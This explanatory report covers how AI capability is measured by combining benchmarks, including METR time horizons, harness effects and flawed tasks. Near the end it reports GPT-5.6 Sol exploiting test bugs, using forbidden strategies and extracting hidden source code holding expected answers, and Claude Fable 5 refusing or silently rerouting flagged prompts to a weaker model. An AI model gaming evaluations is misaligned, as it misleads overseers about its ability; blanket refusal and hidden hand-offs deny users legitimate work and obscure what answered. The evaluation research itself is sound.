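# Measuring general AI capability by combining many benchmarks

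## What it means to measure general capability

A capability index is a number that summarizes how able an artificial intelligence (AI) model is across many kinds of task. Researchers compute it from the model's scores on several tests, because any one test covers a narrow range of skills and soon becomes too easy for newer models. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which its maker, the research organization Epoch AI, likens to an IQ test. Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures people's abilities through tests. Below, "model" means an AI model unless it follows the word "statistical". The AI model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.

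### Benchmarks, scores and the harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. HellaSwag, for instance, consists of 10,042 short scenes, each with four possible continuations, and the model has to pick the plausible one. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

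A score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, compute budget and scoring rules used in the test. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark if one tester lets it reason at length and run code before answering and another requires an immediate answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, warns that scores often depend heavily on such settings. The results it took from outside sources generally did not share one setup.

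Together, the scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The scores in this example are invented. The models run from oldest (A) to newest (F), and the benchmarks run from easiest to hardest.

| Model | Sentence completion | School arithmetic | General knowledge | Science exam | Software repair | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 24% | | | | |
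| B | 71% | 55% | | | | |
| C | 90% | | 60% | | | |
| D | | 86% | | 47% | | |
| E | | | 93% | 75% | 52% | |
| F | | | | 87% | 70% | 9% |

Only 14 of the 36 cells hold a score, and real tables are similarly sparse. Testers seldom run a new model on a benchmark it would ace, or an old model on a benchmark that came out after it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 42% of the cells. MMLU, an older exam across many academic subjects, had scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of software repair, had scores for 21%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which leaves about 80% of their table empty.

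Models A and F have no benchmark in common, so we can't compare them directly. But F beats D on the science exam, D beats B on arithmetic, and B beats A on both tests they share. This suggests that F is more capable than A, but only if we assume that a model that does better on one test tends to do better on the others.

### Why scores rise together

The assumption has a long history in the testing of people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and in how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for Classics and French.

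The relation between groups of tests impressed Spearman more. The four school subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, pitch and music at 0.40, and the school subjects with pitch and music at 0.56. If hearing and schoolwork drew on separate abilities, the correlation between the groups should have been well below the correlations within them. Instead, it was close to their geometric mean (√(0.40 × 0.71) ≈ 0.53), which is about what a single ability behind all six would produce. Spearman inferred that all intellectual activities share, to some degree, a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call this general factor *g* and the pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold.

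Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared the scores of 591 models from a public repository, after removing near-copies, on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, against 0.45 to 0.50 in human samples. Part of the difference is probably due to the tests. Some have thousands of questions, so chance has little effect on the scores, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks, but a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a harder version of MMLU. Some of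 his correlations may be based on as few as five models, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

A positive manifold does not show that one ability lies behind all the scores. Thomson (1916) objected in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that Spearman's cases were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a common element. Thomson argued from experiments with dice. In a simpler version, three dice, *a*, *b* and *c*, are thrown many times, and the scores on three tests are *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *c* + *a*. Any two tests share one die, so every pair correlates at 0.5, but no die enters all three. A statistician who saw only the totals would still find that a single general factor fits them perfectly.

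Modern psychology has kept this explanation and added others. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the "sampling" account, in which any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. Another account, mutualism, holds that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with stronger reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A statistical model that included these mutual effects described the changes better than one based on *g*.

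Krakauer names several other possible explanations for why language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to score higher across benchmarks. (Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of mixed ages because both increase with age.) The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know the benchmarks and try to improve their models' scores on them.

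A capability index can be useful despite this uncertainty, as long as the correlations last. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a "reflective" general factor, which causes the test results, from a "formative" one, which results from them. A stock-market index is formative because it summarizes share prices without causing them to move, and a capability index can be useful in the same way. But the cause of the correlations matters when conditions change. If scores rise together mainly because every developer trains on similar text for the same exams, then a developer who trains differently could produce a model that the index describes badly.

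### The statistical tools

Capability, as the word is used from here on, is a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a statistical model infers from things people can observe, here the scores. The two need a curve to connect them, because capability has no upper limit and a score stops at 100%. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^−x),

where e is about 2.718. At x = 0 the term e^−x equals 1, so p is 1/2, or 50%. At x = 2 it is about 0.135, and p = 1/1.135, or 88%. At x = 4 it is about 0.018, and p comes to 98%. Below zero the curve is a mirror image, with 12% at −2 and 2% at −4. So the first step of two units adds 38 percentage points and the second, equally long, adds 10. Near the top of a benchmark, a large difference in capability leaves only a small difference in score.

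Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from psychometrics, uses this curve to estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions together. In a common version, x is found by subtracting the question's difficulty from the test-taker's ability and multiplying the result by a slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, a test-taker two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance; with a slope of 2, one unit gives the same chance. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded answers. Test-takers don't all have to answer every question, because the search uses only the answers that were recorded. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

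Principal component analysis (PCA) instead rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For two benchmarks with a non-negative correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 90% if r is 0.8 but still 50% if r is zero. Any table has a first component, so the size of its share is more informative than its existence. Plain PCA also needs a complete table, so Krakauer had to go from 39 models down to the 19 that had scores on all five benchmarks.

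R² is a common measure of how well predictions match results. It compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from guessing the average every time. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80%. Guessing the average, 50, gives squared errors of 900, 0 and 900, or 1,800 in all. Predictions of 30, 50 and 70 give 100, 0 and 100, or 200 in all, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, about 0.89. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions that do worse than guessing the average.

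A high R² on the data used in the fit proves little, because a statistical model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any table, including its chance patterns. A held-out test leaves some data out of the fit and checks the predictions only on that data. Ho and colleagues did this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, tested it on the other 40%, and report an R² of 0.85. When they replaced estimated capability with scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the R² was 0.75, and with SWE-bench Verified it was negative. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, gave 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues caution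 that high correlations come easily with so few. They also split the models at random, so the test models came from the same period as those in the fit, and predicting later models is harder.

### Predicting scores and defining intelligence

All of these tools use a model's existing scores to predict how it will score on other tests. Whether the model is intelligent, or how close it has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a different question that requires a definition, though people often read an index as answering it. The best-known definition proposed for AI testing is by the researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what was built into it, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from that experience. Under this definition,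 skill alone is not intelligence. ARC Prize, which has adopted the definition, argues that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data, and it reserves the term AGI for a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. The paper also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

If two systems both score 80% on a set of puzzles, one after practicing on a million similar puzzles and the other after a hundred, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. An index built from these scores ranks them equally, because the scores don't reflect the amount of practice. Neither result is wrong, because the index measures how well a system performs, while Chollet's definition measures how efficiently it learns.

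*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's definition risks being so narrow that its benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Ilić and Gignac use "general" to refer to the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different tests. A population of weak models can show this pattern, just as a population of strong ones can.

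Some of Chollet's worry can still be tested. If the second system learns better, it should outperform the first on tasks that neither has practiced, and an index that rated the two as equals will have predicted badly. This report therefore judges a measure of capability by how well it predicts results that weren't used to build it, compared with the alternatives. The first alternative is the best single benchmark, which costs much less to run than a whole table of them.

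## Why extrapolating a single benchmark score misleads

A steady rise in capability doesn't produce a steady rise in a benchmark score. The simplest way to predict later models' scores is to plot the best score on one benchmark against time and continue the line, and for this reason it fails even when every question on the benchmark is sound.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and the best model's capability rises by 14 points a year. On the logistic curve, x is 0.2 × (capability − 150). In year 1 capability is 122, so x is −5.6 and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^5.6), or 0.4%. The last two columns show what a forecaster would predict by drawing a straight line through two neighboring years.

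| Year | Capability | x | Expected score | Line through years 1 and 2 | Line through years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | −5.6 | 0.4% | | |
| 2 | 136 | −2.8 | 5.7% | | |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 50% | 11% | |
| 4 | 164 | 2.8 | 94% | 16% | 94% |
| 5 | 178 | 5.6 | 99.6% | 22% | 139% |

In year 2, a forecaster who has seen a gain of five percentage points expects a score of 11% in year 3, but the score is 50%. A forecaster who starts a year later has seen a gain of 44 points and correctly predicts the year 4 score, but only because the curve is symmetric around 50%. The same line gives 139% for year 5. Someone who looks only at years 4 and 5 sees the score rise by about five points and may conclude that progress has stalled, even though capability rose by 14 points every year.

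The score is informative only for a short time. On this curve, it climbs from 10% to 90% while capability rises by 22 points, which takes about 19 months. Epoch AI says that on real benchmarks, too, models pass through the middle of the range too quickly to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The logit of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the curve by turning the five expected scores back into −5.6, −2.8, 0, 2.8 and 5.6, which lie on a straight line. Ho and colleagues used this transformation when they tested how well single benchmarks predict time horizons. But a real score comes from a limited number of questions. If the benchmark has 50, the year 1 model has an 83% chance of solving none, and the logit of zero is minus infinity. The year 2 model should solve about three but could solve one or five by chance, and the gap between those two results on the logit scale equals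 seven months of progress.

A forecaster also has to know where the steep part of the curve lies, which is hard to estimate from early scores. Even with a fit to 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had scored well on them. A forecaster who relied on such an estimate would predict that the steep rise comes later than it does.

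### Two real records

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, rose through the tier's whole useful range in 14 months. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. In the worked example, the same rise would take 33 points of capability, or about two years and four months.

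However, the first score was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't reliably match a wrong answer in the key, so some of the rise may be due to the corrections. Finding out how much would require running the early models on the new set.

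ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, puts a model in game-like environments without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize recorded a best score of about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. On July 24, the best score was 30%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A straight line through those two results gives about 40% for September 3, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that day.

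GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the standard harness removes the model's internal reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September on the standard harness. Someone who plotted the 99.9% on the same line as the earlier scores would mistake a change of harness for progress. The 62.7% is the right number for a trend, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what the model can do when its user lets it remember. Whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated also depends on which score is used.

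### Scores that rise for other reasons

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark. In the worked example, suppose that such training adds 10 points of capability on this benchmark and nothing elsewhere. The year 2 model then scores 31% instead of 5.7%, and a forecaster who mistakes the increase for general progress will overestimate the model on every other task. *How to game the METR plot* describes how easily this could happen to the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For much of 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length, on publicly known topics. A developer could improve its result by training on those topics, possibly without meaning to. This doesn't establish that any developer did so.

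If benchmark questions leak into the training data, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. One check is to compare its results on public and private tasks. In March 2026 METR did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the model's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks to 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. METR suspects that the gap mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result, rather than a leak. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them, and the model is also strong on other tasks like those in RE-Bench.

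Faulty tasks distort scores in both directions. Errors in the answer key lower good models' scores, and loopholes in the marking program let models gain points without doing the work. For Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged version of its task suite released in January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, generally because of confusing instructions, loopholes or scoring errors.

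The scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer earns credit only if all ten are right. The expected score is p^10. As p rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many "emergent" abilities, which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had, came from scoring rules like this. When they instead scored the arithmetic of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by how much of each answer was wrong, the apparent jump became a gradual rise.

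Later work found that a smoother metric doesn't make every score easy to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered. Partial credit can still give earlier warning of improvement, but a user who needs the whole calculation to be right cares about p^10, the chance that all ten steps are correct.

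### Measuring in hours instead of percentages

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark had questions easy enough for the language models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second, and measured them all by how long a skilled person needs. This scale has no upper limit, and "a task that takes an expert two hours" means more to most readers than "43% on a benchmark".

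For each model METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where β is the slope. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, this comes to about 1.2 hours, so the same model can have a horizon of a day and a half of work or of little more than an hour, depending on the reliability that the user needs.

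To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 has few long ones. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR reports that people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. In its progress report for February 2026, METR described the suite as nearly saturated. From May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

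The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this estimate was twice the one for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, and that the jump contributed to an impression of accelerating progress. With an interval that wide, the apparent acceleration could be a statistical accident. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

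The estimate also depends on tasks far from the horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon *fell* from twelve hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Similarly, METR's software had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of recent models. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered them by up to 20%.

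Failures in one range of task lengths can move the horizon too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. As *How to game the METR plot* points out, the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

The task lengths themselves are uncertain. METR compared estimated lengths with the times of people who later did the tasks, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The highest estimates are probably too high on average, because overestimating a task's length can put it at the top of the list. METR's rough correction for this noise lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% under the type of curve METR usually fits, though the possible range was much wider. *Notes on the Long Tasks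 METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task its author wrote for one of METR's collections, METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

Changing the mix of tasks can change the trend as well as individual results. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 165 days with its previous task suite and every 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

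For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of its 50% time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
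|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks.

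### Four trends that fit the same past

Even with accurate horizons, a forecaster has to decide how to extend the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested four shapes for the growth of ability over time by fitting an IRT model to METR's data. The model keeps METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder on average, but lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A linear rise in ability corresponds to a constant doubling time, because ability in this model tracks the logarithm of task length. The quadratic shape accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down depending on the data, and the saturating shape levels off.

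All four trends fitted the past about equally well, judged by an estimate of how well each would predict results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets. The author takes the 125-year horizon from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
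|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic trends reach the nearer threshold ten months apart and the farther one more than two and a half years apart. Each range is calculated as if its trend had the correct shape, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to choose. The ranges are also too narrow because the calculation treats the human completion times as exact. A curve's success in predicting past results left out of the fit is only weak evidence that it will hold in the future.

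Someone on METR's side replied that its data go back to 2019 and guessed that the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. The author refitted all four shapes to the longer record and again found that they fit about equally well, though a bend in the earlier data made any single smooth trend fit less well. METR defends its constant doubling time because it fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola does, but that comparison leaves out the quadratic and the power law. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, since it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it also means that the early data can't rule out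 a ceiling.

The reanalysis also claimed that METR had overstated its 80% horizons about tenfold. The author had assumed that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty for its length, whereas a randomly chosen task is sometimes unusually hard, which makes the 80% horizon shorter. METR's side replied that its curve already reflects this, at least roughly, because METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together. The author then corrected the description of METR's method but did not accept that METR's figure gives the horizon for a random task. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model, and his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had exaggerated the differences in difficulty by mixing tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length had only been estimated.

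METR revised the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are secondhand, but they suggest that the exponential trend continued after the old suite's tasks had become too short to show it.

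The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on real research work inside the company, where tasks are messier than in a test. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed there with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks inside a company can change from month to month. But self-contained programming tasks with automatic checks differ from ordinary research, even when both take an hour, so a trend in one need not hold for the other.

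## Choosing benchmarks and assembling the score table

Using several benchmarks doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because models are seldom all tested on the same ones. In the invented example below, three benchmarks have difficulties of 120, 140 and 160, and all have a slope of 0.1. Scores in brackets are what a model would have scored on benchmarks it wasn't tested on.

| Model | Capability | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores | Average of all three |
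|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | (95%) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 65% |
| Y | 140 | 88% | 50% | (12%) | 69% | 50% |

Averaging the available scores puts Y 19 points ahead of X, although X is more capable and beats Y by 23 points on the only test they share. Real tables have the same problem, since testers tend to give the newest models the hardest tests. One solution is to run every model on every test, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. This is expensive, and it excludes old models that nobody can run any more. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and adjusts for it, so its table can have missing scores. Both methods still require someone to choose what goes into the table.

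### Which benchmarks to include

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Diversity keeps one skill from dominating the index, and economically valuable tasks tie the index to work that people pay for. A saturated benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models from each other. If few testers use a benchmark, its column in the score table stays almost empty, leaving little data to connect it to the other benchmarks.

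Old models would score near zero on most unsaturated benchmarks, so those benchmarks don't help measure them. Epoch AI therefore added older, easier benchmarks and took the scores from developers' reports. The wider range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise, but the data on the oldest models depends heavily on what developers chose to publish.

Epoch AI began its own testing with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, partly because they were easy to run. Of the five benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list as Epoch AI's own, three test mathematics and one tests software repair. They think their whole collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. It also includes several coding tests but only one of story writing. If a developer concentrates on mathematics, its models score higher on several benchmarks at once, and the index counts this as general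 progress. To see how much this matters, a compiler can refit the index without the mathematics benchmarks and check which models change rank.

Epoch AI's method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rate models by Elo. Elo, a system borrowed from chess, turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into ratings with no fixed maximum. Artificial Analysis does use an Elo rating for AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,700 counts as 60%. The choice of divisor affects how much a lead counts, and dividing by 1,000 instead would make a 100-point lead count for twice as much.

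### Counting the same test twice

Suppose model P scores 80% in mathematics and 50% in coding, and model Q scores 60% and 72%. Q leads on average, 66% to 65%. If we split the mathematics benchmark into two equally difficult halves and enter each as a separate column, P leads 70% to 64%, though no answer has changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two also roughly doubles its weight in their method. They would prefer to work with individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are available.

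Few compilers would split a benchmark on purpose, but some benchmarks overlap anyway. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Even apparently separate tests can share tasks. Artificial Analysis's task list for Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands, includes "swe-bench-astropy-1" and "swe-bench-astropy-2". Judging by their names, both come from SWE-bench.

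Duplicates also make an index look more certain than it is, because the fit treats two copies of the same evidence as independent. Two benchmarks may be duplicates if the models that beat their expected scores on one also beat them on the other by similar amounts. This pattern can also mean that both benchmarks test the same special skill, so the compiler has to look at the tasks. If the tasks overlap heavily, averaging the two columns into one removes the extra weight.

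### Flawed tasks

SWE-bench Verified shows how far faulty tasks can lower the highest possible score. It has 500 tasks, each of which asks a model to fix a real problem in open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed these 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%. The real maximum could be lower, because the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones, or higher, because a model that saw a task in training may know what the faulty test expects.

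The logistic curve rises to 100%, so it underestimates the capability of models near a ceiling below 100%. If a benchmark's ceiling is about 84%, models 30 and 60 points above its difficulty would both score about 84%. With a slope of 0.2, the curve maps that score to a capability only 8 points above the difficulty, so this benchmark would pull both estimates down. In the table, a ceiling appears as a group of leading models with almost the same score on one benchmark but clearly different scores on others.

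Flaws in a benchmark can take time to find. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI judged that SWE-bench Verified had a relatively low error rate. Its main objection was that the tasks were simple. The people who checked them estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also had to correct its own FrontierMath, so even benchmarks written by experts need audits.

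Automatic tests can also accept bad work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalize better ones. Adding the same few points to every score therefore wouldn't correct the ranking. Whoever compiles the table can drop the benchmark, or correct it and run the models again. The corrected version should then get a separate column, because its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

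### Whose scores to use

Epoch AI combines results from its own test runs with results from official leaderboards and primary sources such as developers' reports. It uses the same documented settings for every model in its own runs, but it can test only models it has access to, and some benchmarks that other organizations run would cost it too much.

Developers have an incentive to publish their best scores. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that gap equals about two index points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, which testers often don't report, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic selected a favorable score.

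Choosing the best of several results inflates scores even when every result is reported accurately. If a developer tries five equally good setups whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best will be about 3.5 points above the average. Developers can also leave out benchmarks on which their model did badly, and nobody can detect this from the published scores. Epoch AI relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards to reduce the bias, since results from both are published whatever the outcome. It also compares developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own.

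The compiler can introduce the same bias. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model under different settings, they took the highest, which gives widely tested models more chances at a lucky score. But taking the highest score also helps because a bad setup can hide what a model is able to do. For example, Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, worse than guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format.

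### Which harness and which settings

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarizes an Epoch AI analysis of why scores vary. Scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the testing software and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The provider, the company whose servers run the model, causes the largest variation. Anyone compiling a score table should therefore record the provider along with the rest of the harness.

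Some harnesses are built for a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out results from the many programs developers have written to guide a model through SWE-bench Verified. Nobody is likely to run such a program on several other benchmarks, so it adds little to the comparison, and its one high score would exaggerate the model's general capability. Even a general harness can change, as when Epoch AI significantly upgraded the one it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Scores from before and after such an upgrade don't belong in the same column.

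A model's score also depends on its settings. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, offers five levels of effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score on its index rose from 58 at the lowest level to 66 at the highest, while the amount of text the model produced grew elevenfold. That eight-point difference is larger than the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both at full effort. Each effort level needs its own row, because a row that combines low-effort scores from one source with high-effort scores from another doesn't describe any system that someone could use.

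### Models that refuse or hand over tasks

Testers of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, couldn't always tell which model had answered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic screened every prompt for questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. The system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only a separate log showed the switch.

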